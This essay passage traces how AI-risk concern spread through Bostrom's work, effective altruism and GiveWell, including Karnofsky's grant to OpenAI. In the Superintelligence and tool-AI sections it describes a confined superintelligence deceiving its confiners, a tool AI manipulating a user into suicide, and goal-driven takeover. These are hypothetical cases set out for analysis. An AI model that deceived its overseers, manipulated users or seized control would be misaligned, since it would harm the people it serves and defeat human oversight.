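of delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom wrote "over 10 million". He concluded that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, should make reducing existential risk the first priority, and the second, third and fourth. In a later paper, *Existential Risk*, he called the rule "maxipok", for maximising the probability of an OK outcome.

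The number of people per star cancels out of this comparison, so a reader who finds 10³⁸ absurd can use another number and still get ten million years. The population figures matter only when someone compares preventing extinction with work on a different problem, such as malaria.

### What the result depends on

Bostrom gave a future life the same weight as a present one, but economists often discount the future. At a discount rate of 1% a year, each year of delay loses about 1% of the future's value, so reducing extinction risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about one year instead of ten million. Bostrom thought his conclusion could hold with some discounting, but the figure of ten million years holds only if the discount rate is close to zero.

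Some philosophers reject the premise more fundamentally. On a "person-affecting" view, an act is good only if it is good for somebody, and a person who never exists loses nothing. Bostrom estimated that on this view, extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive in 2003. He put that loss in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, which would make preventing extinction one important cause among several. He added that if some people alive today might live to enjoy the settled universe, a person-affecting utilitarian also has a reason to hurry, since those people would die of old age if settlement came too late. Such a utilitarian has to balance safety against speed, whereas a total utilitarian should always choose safety.

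Bostrom's argument also requires a very large future, though it need not include other galaxies. Earth may stay habitable for another half a billion years, and ten billion people living a century each would add up to 5 × 10¹⁶ lives, several million times the present population. The greater difficulty is that humanity must also survive all the other dangers. If it faced a 1% chance of extinction every century, its expected future would be only about 100 centuries, and averting one catastrophe would be worth far less. The argument works best if the danger is concentrated in a short period, after which people are fairly safe.

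The third premise is that people should maximise expected value, the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability. On this rule, a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million lives is as good as saving one life for certain. Many people who accept the first two premises balk at this one.

The calculation favours work on the preventable threats most likely to destroy the future, whether or not they involve AI. A reader in 2003 could have spent the money on reducing the risk from nuclear weapons or nanotechnology. AI became the priority for people who also accepted something like Yudkowsky's argument about goals.

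Some readers soon treated the paper as advice on giving. In *Astronomical Waste*, a post on his Bayesian Investor Blog, Peter (2007) read Bostrom as arguing that, on nearly any ethical view that isn't selfish or parochial, philanthropy should go mainly to preventing extinction.

### The institute and its neighbours

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in November 2005, with money from James Martin, a futurist who had made a fortune in technology. The institute belonged to the philosophy faculty, and Oxford closed it in 2024. The researchers named meeting rooms after Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov, two Soviet officers who may each have prevented a nuclear war. Khatchadourian sensed a belief there that a few technically minded people working in obscurity might save the world.

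Toby Ord, who started Giving What We Can with William MacAskill in 2009, was a researcher at the institute. He and Bostrom had co-written a 2006 paper on bias in applied ethics. John Broome, whom Bostrom thanked for comments on "Astronomical Waste", later supervised MacAskill's doctorate. In 2011 the founders of Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, a careers service, set up the Centre for Effective Altruism as a parent organisation for both, and it shared an office with Bostrom's institute. The first effective altruists had almost certainly heard the argument.

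The early effective altruists didn't act on the risk from superintelligence at first. For about five years after it began, Giving What We Can asked its members to give to poverty relief in developing countries. Toby Ord, its co-founder, may have thought poverty was the better cause, or only that strangers would find it easier to support.

Their philosophy still left them open to the argument. Derek Parfit, who taught at Oxford, had asked readers of his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger one would end human history. Effective altruists had also committed themselves to comparing causes, so they could not ignore Bostrom as a charity that only wanted to relieve poverty could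 have. In a talk in favour of fighting poverty, *Why Global Poverty?*, the programmer Jeff Kaufman told his audience that a cause had to do more good than anything else they could be doing, and existential risk was one of the main alternatives.

### Brian Tomasik and future suffering

Brian Tomasik became interested in AI through his concern about suffering, especially that of animals. In essays he began publishing online in the 2000s, he agreed that the future could be enormous but asked how much pain it would contain. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, from 2011, warns that people who settle space might run simulations full of suffering minds or spread wildlife to other planets, where most animals would die young and painfully, as they do on Earth.

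For someone who cares most about preventing suffering, extinction is not clearly the worst outcome, and making sure humanity spreads through the galaxy could do harm. Tomasik still thought AI was very important, because whoever or whatever controlled a superintelligence would decide what the future contained. In 2013 he helped found the Foundational Research Institute to study this. His argument requires a large future and a willingness to act on expected value, but it does not require the belief that creating more happy people is good, which is the part of Bostrom's case that many philosophers reject.

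### The debate of 2013

In 2013 the Centre for Effective Altruism held a "weekend away" with a debate on whether global poverty, animal welfare or extinction risk was the best cause. Katja Grace, who was there, recalls in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* that extinction risk won, meaning that more of the audience moved towards it than away. She gives no figures, and an audience can shift towards a view without most of it agreeing. People who spend a weekend comparing causes are also unusually willing to change theirs. The debate was about extinction in general, so we can't tell from the result how many of them were afraid of AI.

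Tom Ash argued for fighting global poverty. In a version of the speech he reworked the following January, he asked where he should give £5,000. The Against Malaria Foundation, which handed out bed nets, could then save a life for an estimated $2,500, or about £1,600, so the gift would probably save at least one person and perhaps three. He challenged the other side to name a charity that would do better. He also thought that people who work on speculative causes overrate their abilities, and that the cleverest are the best at rationalising. He added that economic development might turn out to be the best protection against extinction.

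Ash argued as a total utilitarian, which he thought was about the most favourable assumption he could grant his opponents. Many thoughtful people hold views that give future people no weight, or that say the rich owe something to the poor, and he thought an unsure donor should hedge by leaning towards helping the poor. But hedging favours the poor only if the donor also limits how much weight he gives to very large numbers. Otherwise, if he gives Bostrom's view even a 10% chance of being right and multiplies by what is at stake, the case for helping future people is easily stronger.

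The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work had first persuaded many in the audience to give to the poor, also turned to the risk of human extinction. In August 2013 he and two younger colleagues published an essay on preventing it.

### "Superintelligence" and its critics

Bostrom had planned to write a book about all the existential risks. The chapter on AI kept growing, so he moved it to a new file, which became the book. *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, twelve years after he had put AI fourth on his list, and became a best-seller.

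Much of it describes how a machine could go badly wrong while doing what its makers had asked. A discussion on the website of the IEET, a think tank that Bostrom had co-founded, covers three kinds of "malignant" failure. In "perverse instantiation", the machine achieves its stated goal in a way nobody wanted, such as making people smile by paralysing their faces. In "infrastructure profusion", it turns everything within reach into equipment for pursuing its goal. "Mind crime" is harm to conscious minds inside the machine's own simulations, a concern close to Tomasik's.

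Singer and Parfit treated the book as important work, and Bill Gates recommended it. Elon Musk and Sam Altman also read it before they founded OpenAI. Grace ran an online reading group on it. Most of the people who dismissed it worked in AI. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". Jaron Lanier of Microsoft told Khatchadourian that the argument was really about religion, and that Bostrom's side was dramatising its beliefs with a story about the end of days.

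The more serious doubts were about the concept of superintelligence. Eric Horvitz, then president of the main professional association for AI researchers, had gathered colleagues at Asilomar in California in 2009 to consider the long-term dangers, and most of them were sceptical. Nobody fully understands what intelligence is, so it is hard to say whether a machine could keep gaining more of it or where the limit would be. A machine might need slow experience of the world as well as better code. It might also break itself while trying to rewrite its own program. Robin Hanson had raised similar objections against Yudkowsky.

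Bostrom agreed that we learn little from a single scale. He wrote that if somebody proved a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would still have no idea what it could do. He argued instead that a machine that far surpassed people at particular abilities, such as planning, persuasion, hacking and research, would be dangerous whatever anyone called it. David McAllester, who led the long-term group at Asilomar, replied more modestly that he was not comfortable claiming 99% certainty that people were safe for fifty years. His doubt is a good reason to study the question, but it does not establish that anyone in 2009 could have done useful work on it.

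Bostrom was less certain than his reputation suggests. He wrote in *Superintelligence* that many of the book's points were probably wrong. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) complained that some reviewers had misread him on timing. He said it was difficult to predict when superintelligent machines would arrive.

### EA Global 2015

From 31 July to 2 August 2015, effective altruists met at Google's offices in Mountain View, California, for the first of that year's three EA Global conferences. Musk, Bostrom, Stuart Russell and Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, discussed AI on the best-known panel. Bostrom also gave a talk on what is lost when technology is delayed, which EA Global (2015) released as *Astronomical stakes*.

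Dylan Matthews, a journalist who admired effective altruism, came away worried from a weekend with its supporters at Google. In Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), he wrote that the movement had begun with global poverty and was turning into a way of funding computer science. Several people told him that poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison. He noticed that the movement was very white, very male and full of people from the technology industry, and suspected that computer scientists had persuaded one another that computer science would save the world.

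Other observers thought he had mistaken one panel for the whole movement. The Earthbound Report (2015) said the Melbourne conference had a whole session on parasitic worms. Animal Charity Evaluators reported that animal advocates were well represented among the speakers and attendees at the Google event. *Effective altruism is a big tent*, a reply from inside the movement, noted that just before the AI panel the audience had heard from Jacqueline Fuller, who directed $100 million a year of Google's money to education, development and renewable energy. These replies are fair about the movement in 2015, but they do not address whether the argument for focusing on AI was sound or which way the movement was going.

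*My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021) reprints a passage in which Matthews also objected to the argument. People at the conference had told him that even a minute reduction in AI risk outweighs any amount of poverty relief, because 10⁵² future people might depend on it. He answered that this logic could be used to defend almost anything. In his example, a wizard offers to save humanity with a spell for $10. By that logic, a donor who thinks there is a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance that the wizard is telling the truth should still pay, because the expected benefit is a trillion lives saved.

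Bostrom and Yudkowsky had both written about this problem. Yudkowsky described it on Overcoming Bias in 2007 under the name "Pascal's mugging", and Bostrom published a dialogue in which an unarmed mugger talks Pascal out of his wallet by promising an enormous reward. Neither had a solution that satisfied everyone, but they could say that AI was a different case because the probability involved was not tiny. Scott Alexander made this reply to Matthews the same month, arguing that nobody knows enough to put dozens of zeros after the decimal point in the chance that AI safety research will help. A year later, when Grace surveyed AI researchers, their median estimate for an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5%.

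A donor needs to know how much a gift would reduce the risk, which may be very little even if the risk is large. If $100 million of research would cut the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, a $1,000 gift would cut it by one in a hundred million. That is equivalent to saving about 70 lives, counting only the seven billion people alive in 2015, and far more than bed nets would save for the same money. If the research would achieve nothing, the gift would save nobody, when it could have bought bed nets and helped prevent a death from malaria. In 2015 there was hardly any evidence about which was closer to the truth.

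## How GiveWell changed its mind about AI risk, 2012–2017

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell in 2007 to find the charities that do the most good with a donation. They looked for programmes with proven results, such as handing out bed nets, and were suspicious of nearly everything else. But in 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI because of the risks from AI. Karnofsky wrote at length about why he had been sceptical of AI risk and why he changed his mind, so his is probably the best-documented case of an effective altruist coming to take it seriously.

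He first heard the argument in 2007, from acquaintances who followed Yudkowsky. In 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. But he did not think donating to the Singularity Institute was a good use of money. Readers kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the institute, and in May 2012 he answered them in full on LessWrong.

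### The critique of 2012

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, put the chance of disaster above 90% if anyone switched on an all-powerful AI with a goal of its own, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument that its goal was safe. Cryptographers have decades of practice at proving codes secure, and they still make mistakes in the proofs or define "secure" wrongly. The designers of a superintelligence would have no such practice and no chance to experiment first. The Singularity Institute hoped to build an AI of this kind, or to write the theory for whoever did. Karnofsky concluded that its work would most likely have no effect, and that if it had one, it would make extinction more likely.

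Karnofsky thought the institute had ignored a safer way to build AI, which was to make it a tool rather than an agent. Both start by calculating which action would best achieve some aim, given the available data. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool explains it to the user, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Google Maps, for example, is a tool. It was far better than Karnofsky at planning a route, but it only scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can choose another. Programmers can build a tool by leaving out the action, if they can keep it separate from the calculation.

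Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011) had already debated the idea of building AI as a tool. It differs from Drexler's confinement plan because a confined superintelligence has goals, and so has a reason to deceive the people confining it. A tool would have no more reason to deceive its user than Google Maps does. Karnofsky believed that practically all software could run as a tool, and that a very capable tool could help people work out how to build a safe agent later.

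Some people had told him that somebody would build agents anyway, to get ahead of rivals. He replied that a programmer reckless enough to do that would not slow down to apply the institute's theory either, so the world would need security measures instead. This assumes that AI developers are either careful or reckless. A company might insist on building agents for profit and still gladly use a safety theory that somebody else had already worked out.

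Karnofsky also doubted that anyone could write useful theory so early. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet existed. He also saw an over 90% chance that the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

Karnofsky's complaints about the organisation were harsher. It claimed to have found one of the most important problems in the world, yet hardly anyone with relevant expertise had endorsed it. Its best-known supporters, Peter Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, seemed to him to disagree with it. Its staff and supporters thought they were unusually rational but had achieved little, and they avoided tests that they might fail. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080. He advised donors who cared about human extinction to put their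 money in a fund until a better organisation came along.

### The institute's replies

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, read a draft and accepted most of the complaints about management. In the comments under Karnofsky's post, he wrote that he had phoned the institute's advisers when he took the job, and most of them said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He was making reforms he could have found in *Nonprofits for Dummies*. Yudkowsky added that he had known he couldn't run the organisation himself, and that the people he had hoped would run it hadn't managed to either.

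Neither man changed his position on tool AI. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, argued that "show people a plan" sounds safe only because it is in English, and that somebody would have to turn it into mathematics. Suppose the chess computer Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn and the user asks why. The full answer is a search through billions of positions, which nobody could follow. The programmers might tell a more powerful machine to prefer advice that people understand and that turns out to be accurate. But that would give the machine a reason to choose its words for their effect on the listener. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a LessWrong reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself, which ends the disease at no cost.

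Yudkowsky concluded that building a safe tool would require much the same experts as building a safe agent. He also denied that most software needs a person's approval before it acts. A car adjusts its own fuel mixture, and trading programs buy and sell shares within microseconds, because asking a person would be too slow. The institute had been accused of neglecting an obvious solution, but he pointed out that the solution had not been obvious to I. J. Good, Vernor Vinge or Demis Hassabis.

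In his reply, he made a stronger case that a tool could be dangerous than that it would be as dangerous as an agent, and in the comments he allowed that there might be some difference. A systems administrator commenting on Karnofsky's post may have seen the practical problem more clearly than either of them. He said that whenever one of his programs answered a question reliably, he gave it the power to act on the answer so that it would stop bothering him. AI companies have since done something similar with chatbots, which at first only answered questions and now also carry out tasks.

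### The assessment of 2015

In 2011 GiveWell began looking at causes whose results it could not easily measure. This work became Open Philanthropy, backed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) summarized what its staff had learned about AI by that August. They called it a shallow overview and warned that they had checked it less thoroughly than their usual recommendations.

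They found very little money in the field. MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, and Bostrom's institute at Oxford each had a budget of about $1 million a year. Elon Musk had just given $10 million to another non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, to distribute to researchers. His gift equaled about five years of the two institutes' combined spending, so for a while Karnofsky wondered whether the field still needed his help.

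GiveWell's staff now thought it plausible that people could lose control of an advanced AI. Like Yudkowsky in his debate with Hanson, they argued that a small gain in intelligence can bring an enormous gain in power, so a slightly more intelligent machine might leave people as dependent on its decisions as many other species are on ours. They pointed out that engineers can show a bridge is safe because it has one job and faces a limited range of conditions, which would not be true of a machine that could do almost anything. They also warned that a country that expected a rival to make major advances in AI might upset the balance of nuclear deterrence. Dario Amodei, one of GiveWell's scientific advisers, suggested that this might be among the most serious and least studied risks.

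The overview still included Karnofsky's point that tools might come before agents, but as one uncertainty among several. Another was how quickly AI would improve. Chess programs had taken decades to go from the level of a good tournament player to beating everyone, so people might have plenty of warning. The staff thought that with so much at stake, this uncertainty was a reason to prepare.

Many AI researchers had signed an open letter in January 2015 that called for work on making AI "robust and beneficial". GiveWell treated the letter as a reason for concern whatever the signatories had meant by it. If they thought people might lose control of AI, they were experts who agreed with Bostrom. If they had signed without thinking about that danger, the people best placed to study it weren't doing so. The argument would have been weaker if experts had considered the danger and had good reasons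 to dismiss it. GiveWell's staff wrote to senior computer scientists, went to a conference on the subject and read the published criticism of *Superintelligence*, but found no reasons they considered convincing. Like Stuart Russell, they thought many critics were attacking a weaker argument, about machines that come to hate people.

A sceptic could question whether Muehlhauser was an impartial judge of the critics. He had left MIRI and was now a research analyst at GiveWell, and the overview recommended a collection of objections and replies that he had compiled outside his work there.

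### What he said had persuaded him

Karnofsky announced the change in September 2016 in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. A much longer companion document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, explains how his views changed and how much each influence mattered.

New arguments mattered surprisingly little. When Karnofsky skimmed *Superintelligence* before it came out, he thought Bostrom was making much the same case as MIRI, only more clearly and carefully. The biggest change was in his explanation of why so few experts agreed with the case. In 2012 he had assumed that any important subject has its experts, and that AI researchers must know a strong objection that they weren't bothering to explain. He guessed it was something like his own argument about tools.

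Then in 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues seemed uninterested in the danger, or afraid of looking silly, but had no particular reason for dismissing it. He still expected AI researchers to ignore or attack Bostrom's book. Instead it was widely praised, Russell agreed that the problem was real, and none of the critics he read used the tool argument. Reports from the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 convinced him that there was no hidden objection. He decided that the subject had no established experts, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about it than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

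Progress in deep learning came second. In 2012 Karnofsky had imagined software that could show its reasoning, which is very hard to do with a large neural network. He also learned about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. He thought this method might produce an effective agent more easily than an effective tool. He kept the idea of tools but thought it more likely to fail.

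Karnofsky also came to trust the people making the argument. He had once thought that MIRI's supporters relied on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous number of future lives. *Conversation on existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014) records one of the discussions that corrected this impression. He found that staff at MIRI and Bostrom's institute generally thought the important scenarios had a probability of at least 1% or 10%, and could explain why. He was particularly impressed by Carl Shulman, a researcher he had known since GiveWell's early days. MIRI had also become better run.

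Karnofsky considered whether he had changed his mind because his social circle had changed. He thought this was a factor, "though a relatively minor one". He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute and now worked for Open Philanthropy, but said he had little other social contact with effective altruists.

His friends had more influence on his view of how soon the danger might arrive. By 2016 he thought there was a real chance that within twenty years AI would change the world as much as farming or industry had, which was one reason he made AI risk a major priority. He relied less on surveys of researchers than on long discussions with Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three young AI researchers he described as close friends. He acknowledged that they were not a representative sample and that relying on them too heavily was risky.

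### The grant to OpenAI

OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the grant in response. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), it recommended paying OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. Each year's payment was about ten times MIRI's 2015 budget.

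Open Philanthropy wanted influence at OpenAI more than it wanted to fund any particular research. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within twenty years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than any group that studied risk without building advanced systems. A donor with a seat on the board could encourage safety research there and learn how the field worked. When OpenAI was founded, Open Philanthropy disagreed with its emphasis on distributing AI widely, because some discoveries might need to stay secret. By 2017, Open Philanthropy was no longer aware of any clear disagreement.

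The announcement ended by disclosing that Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Open Philanthropy considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two laboratories most worth working with, largely because of its technical advisers' views. It also consulted technical advisers about the grant to OpenAI. It did not name the advisers it relied on, but two of its technical advisers worked at OpenAI.

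### Evidence or friendship

In 2007 Karnofsky met some of the people who worried about AI. He enjoyed their company and their blogs, but in 2012 he still advised donors not to fund their main organisation, so friendship alone does not explain why he later agreed with them. He had also said publicly beforehand what would change his mind, above all better endorsements and clear answers to his objections. He was not selling anything, and GiveWell's reputation depended on not falling for this kind of appeal.

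But it is hard to tell how much he was swayed by the evidence and how much by the people around him. He moved to San Francisco just before his views began to shift, and the researchers most willing to discuss the dangers of AI at length were presumably those who already took them seriously. People are also poor judges of how much their friends have influenced them.

Concern for respectability may also have influenced Karnofsky. Once public figures had praised Bostrom's book and hundreds of scientists had signed a letter, an evaluator risked much less by agreeing with Yudkowsky. Karnofsky considered whether he had held out to avoid low-status people and ideas, and said it did not feel that way to him. He had said he doubted MIRI because it lacked endorsements, so responding honestly to new evidence and wanting to stay respectable would both have moved him in the same direction at about the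 same time.

There is a fairly good case that Karnofsky followed the evidence in coming to believe that AI was dangerous, but a considerably weaker one that he did so in making the grant to OpenAI. Someone can fear superintelligence and still think it unwise to fund a laboratory that is trying to build it. To judge the grant, he had to decide whether OpenAI's leaders were trustworthy and whether a director could influence them, when he was about to marry into the family of one of its researchers. Disclosing his ties was honest, but it was no substitute for having someone without ties make the decision. One effective altruist argued online that the movement's institutions should avoid even the appearance of impropriety, because outsiders otherwise have to work out for themselves how suspicious each case is.

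### Did the money speed up the race?

The grant later became part of a larger dispute about whether effective altruists had helped create the competition they feared. In 2026 Rob Bensinger, who had worked for MIRI for many years, accused them of being a major early source of money and talent for two of the leading AI companies. He thought the excuse that somebody else would have done the same was weaker for them than for most people who speed up a race, because so few others had their combination of abilities and beliefs. He was not sure that they had done more harm than good, and put the chance that their overall effect on the risk was positive at about 55%.

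Scott Alexander replied that MIRI had a worse record. It had introduced DeepMind's founders to investors, helped interest Musk and Altman in AI, and told Silicon Valley for years that superintelligence would be immensely powerful. Investors paid more attention to the promise of power than to the warning. Alexander also thought that if worried people had stayed away from the labs, companies that cared less about safety would have raced anyway. The race might have started a few years later, but he saw little use in a delay while nobody was paying attention to the danger.

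Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought both men had misunderstood what the other people in the dispute believed. He thought Alexander's attack on MIRI was unfair, and he was less impressed than Alexander by what safety-minded people had achieved inside the companies.

Open Philanthropy's money alone probably did not speed up OpenAI much. OpenAI had other large funders, and Open Philanthropy said it was comfortable with its share of the funding. But if OpenAI could have found the $30 million elsewhere, the grant was worth making only if Karnofsky's board seat changed what the company did. Talent is harder to replace than money, so Bensinger's charge is more serious when it concerns the researchers who joined the laboratories because they were worried about AI.

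## Why these communities took up the subject before others

By 2015 the argument for worrying about superintelligence was easy to find. Turing had broadcast a version of it, Wiener had published another in *Science*, and Bostrom's book was a best-seller. But most of the people who had based their careers or donations on it were rationalists or effective altruists.

### Five explanations

Members of these communities tend to say that anyone could have taken up the argument, and that they were unusually willing to follow an argument to a strange conclusion. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, points out that moral philosophers argue about bizarre cases all the time and mostly ignore their conclusions outside the classroom. Rationalists and effective altruists are unusual because they act on some of these conclusions. If this willingness explains why they took up the subject early, they should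 also have taken up other strange ideas, including some that came to nothing.

A less flattering account is that the early concern came mostly from Yudkowsky and the audience he attracted. He was worried about AI years before he had many readers, he used it as an example throughout his essays, and the people who stayed were the ones who liked those essays. If this account is right, the concern should be strongest among his closest readers, and a similar movement with different founders should have ended up with a different cause.

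Some philosophers emphasise the calculation in "Astronomical Waste". If future people count as much as present ones, even a small chance of extinction outweighs almost any other problem. On this account, people's concern about AI should depend on their ethics. Those who accept the calculation should care about AI much more than those who reject it, even if they think a disaster is unlikely.

Critics often explain the belief by its history. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, trace it to transhumanism and from there to eugenics. Robert Geraci, who studies religion, found that popular books about AI follow the pattern of Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world. If people inherited the belief in this way, others with the same background should share it, and believers should keep believing and pick a new date when a predicted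 date for the arrival of superintelligence passes.

Other critics point to money, jobs and self-regard. Salon's *Selling longtermism* (2022) describes a movement that spent years gaining influence behind the scenes before starting a media campaign, and notes that the careers service 80,000 Hours rated building effective altruism a "highest priority". It is also flattering for clever people to believe that a few of them can save the world. If these rewards sustain concern about superintelligence, that concern should rise and fall with the money available.

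These accounts are compatible, because one factor could have started the concern and another could have spread it. One way to compare the accounts is to look at people who resembled rationalists and effective altruists in some respect but did not take up the cause.

### People who knew the argument and did something else

Turing, Wiener and Good helped to invent the argument, yet none of them started a movement. Wiener acted on his fears about technology, but he put his effort into dangers that he thought were close. After the war he publicly refused to help with military research, and in 1949 he wrote to the head of the American car workers' union to warn that automatic factories would put its members out of work. He took the larger danger seriously too, and Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes his warning in 1960 that "the dominance of the machine comes nearer and nearer" as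 machines improve.

Taking up the subject depended on circumstances as well as on a strange argument and a willingness to act. In 1960 computers were so weak that people could readily leave the problem to somebody else, and those who worried about it had no easy way to find one another. By the late 1990s a teenager without a degree could argue with Hanson and Bostrom on a mailing list, and a few years later he could ask people who had made fortunes in software to fund his institute.

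Ray Kurzweil shared the transhumanist background but was hopeful. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045. He discussed the dangers at length and conceded that no technical barrier would reliably contain a machine more intelligent than its makers. He proposed encouraging liberty and tolerance in society now, in the hope that the machines that society produced would share those values.

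Transhumanism can explain why Yudkowsky expected superintelligence, but not why he feared it. As a teenager he was at least as hopeful as Kurzweil, and he changed his mind because of an argument about goals. Kurzweil thought of future machines as the descendants of human civilisation, whereas Yudkowsky came to think that they would have only as much in common with us as people managed to build into them.

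Academic AI researchers knew far more about computers than either group, and they stayed away from the subject despite knowing the argument. In 2008–2009, a panel that Eric Horvitz assembled for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) discussed an intelligence explosion and reported overall scepticism about it and about a large-scale loss of control. Its members still thought it would be worth studying how to understand and check the behaviour of complex systems, to avoid surprises. Their conclusions were reasonable in 2009, when no program could hold a sensible conversation.

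Researchers also risked losing funding if they worked on AI safety. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) quotes a computer science professor who said that if he were a better person he might spend more time on AI safety, but he would then lose his funding and could not support as many students. The quotation comes from a set of 46 interviews with effective altruists, transhumanists and people who study existential risk, carried out between 2016 and 2021 in the San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge and London, with 15 more added later. Interviews like these record the reasons people give but don't measure how common each reason is.

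Many researchers seem to have put off dealing with the argument more than they rejected it. When Geoffrey Hinton began warning about AI in 2023, he said he had previously thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He found the danger urgent once he thought they might be close. The rationalists took up the argument without waiting for the machines to improve, as one would expect of people unusually ready to act on an argument alone.

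### The effective altruists who stayed with malaria

Effective altruists who kept giving to global health are probably the best comparison, because they shared the philosophy, friends and conferences of those who moved to AI and had heard the same arguments. One of them told Taillandier and colleagues that giving to malaria charities did not have the highest expected value, but that he doubted the longtermist figures because "they are kind of like magic numbers".

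A graduate student in computer science at first disagreed with the arguments about AI safety because they seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. He said he changed his mind after "thinking more about population ethics", the branch of philosophy that asks how much it matters whether future people exist. He attributed the change to his ethics rather than to learning something new about computers, so his case fits the explanation based on concern for future lives about as well as one interview can.

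Many effective altruists stayed focused on global poverty, which remained the most popular cause in the movement's own surveys until at least 2019. GiveWell claimed to have directed more than $140 million to charities in 2018, whereas Open Philanthropy gave a little over $270 million to AI safety in the eight years from 2016 to 2023. A researcher at Open Philanthropy told the interviewers that the leaders' interest in existential risk had caused "a little bit of a disconnect" with everyone else. Hearing the argument from people they trusted was evidently not enough to convert most effective altruists, at least in those years.

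Counting future lives explains much less about the rationalists. Yudkowsky had largely changed his mind before Bostrom published his calculation, and he expected superintelligence within his own lifetime. Brennan says that people who worry about AI generally expect it well before 2100, and that no significant number of them have rearranged their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance. Somebody who thinks the danger is near and fairly likely doesn't need future generations to make it important. A 1% chance of killing everyone alive today is equivalent to

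0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000 deaths,

or about 130 years of deaths from malaria at the current rate of roughly 600,000 a year. Future lives become essential to the case only for a person who thinks the chance is tiny, or who doubts that his work would reduce it by much.

The calculation also doesn't determine which danger to work on. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) describe another route to catastrophe. Human rights violations could weaken democracy, weakened countries could fail to cooperate, and humanity could then be unable to deal with an existential threat. They consider this about as plausible as a disaster caused by misaligned AI, and suspect that longtermists neglect it because long causal chains are harder to model. They may underrate the case for working on AI, but they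 are right that choosing it requires a reason beyond the calculation. For most effective altruists, that reason was the argument about goals, which they got from Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

### Transhumanism, eugenics and the end of the world

Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism (the belief that superhuman intelligence is coming fairly soon), cosmism (close to extropianism), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. As evidence, they use the movements' writings and the fact that some people belonged to several of them. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, says their work aims to explain how AGI became a dominant goal in AI and what motivates people to build it.

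Gebru and Torres trace the motive to Anglo-American eugenics. In their account, as summarised in Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), the first wave of eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children, and the second hoped to do it with technologies such as genetic engineering. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres treat utopia and apocalypse as parts of the same belief. They can therefore account for both Kurzweil and Yudkowsky, since each thinks AI will decide the fate of humanity, but this does not explain why one is hopeful and the other afraid.

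Brennan accepts part of this. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that slowing it will cost lives, yet both assume that human minds are not special, that the future will soon be very strange, and that intelligence can spread to other stars. The acronym helps outsiders by naming these shared assumptions. A medieval peasant would likewise see that Republicans and Democrats agree about voting and free speech, even though they seem to agree about little else.

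But Brennan thinks Torres confuses the assumptions behind a conversation with the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to live forever or become posthuman, and can accept some strange conclusions while rejecting others. Rationalists call this "getting off the crazy train", and Brennan admits they are bad at explaining why they stop where they do. Some of them work on preventing engineered pandemics and give a fifth of their salary to malaria charities, which makes them look less like followers of a doctrine but also less consistent than they would like to be.

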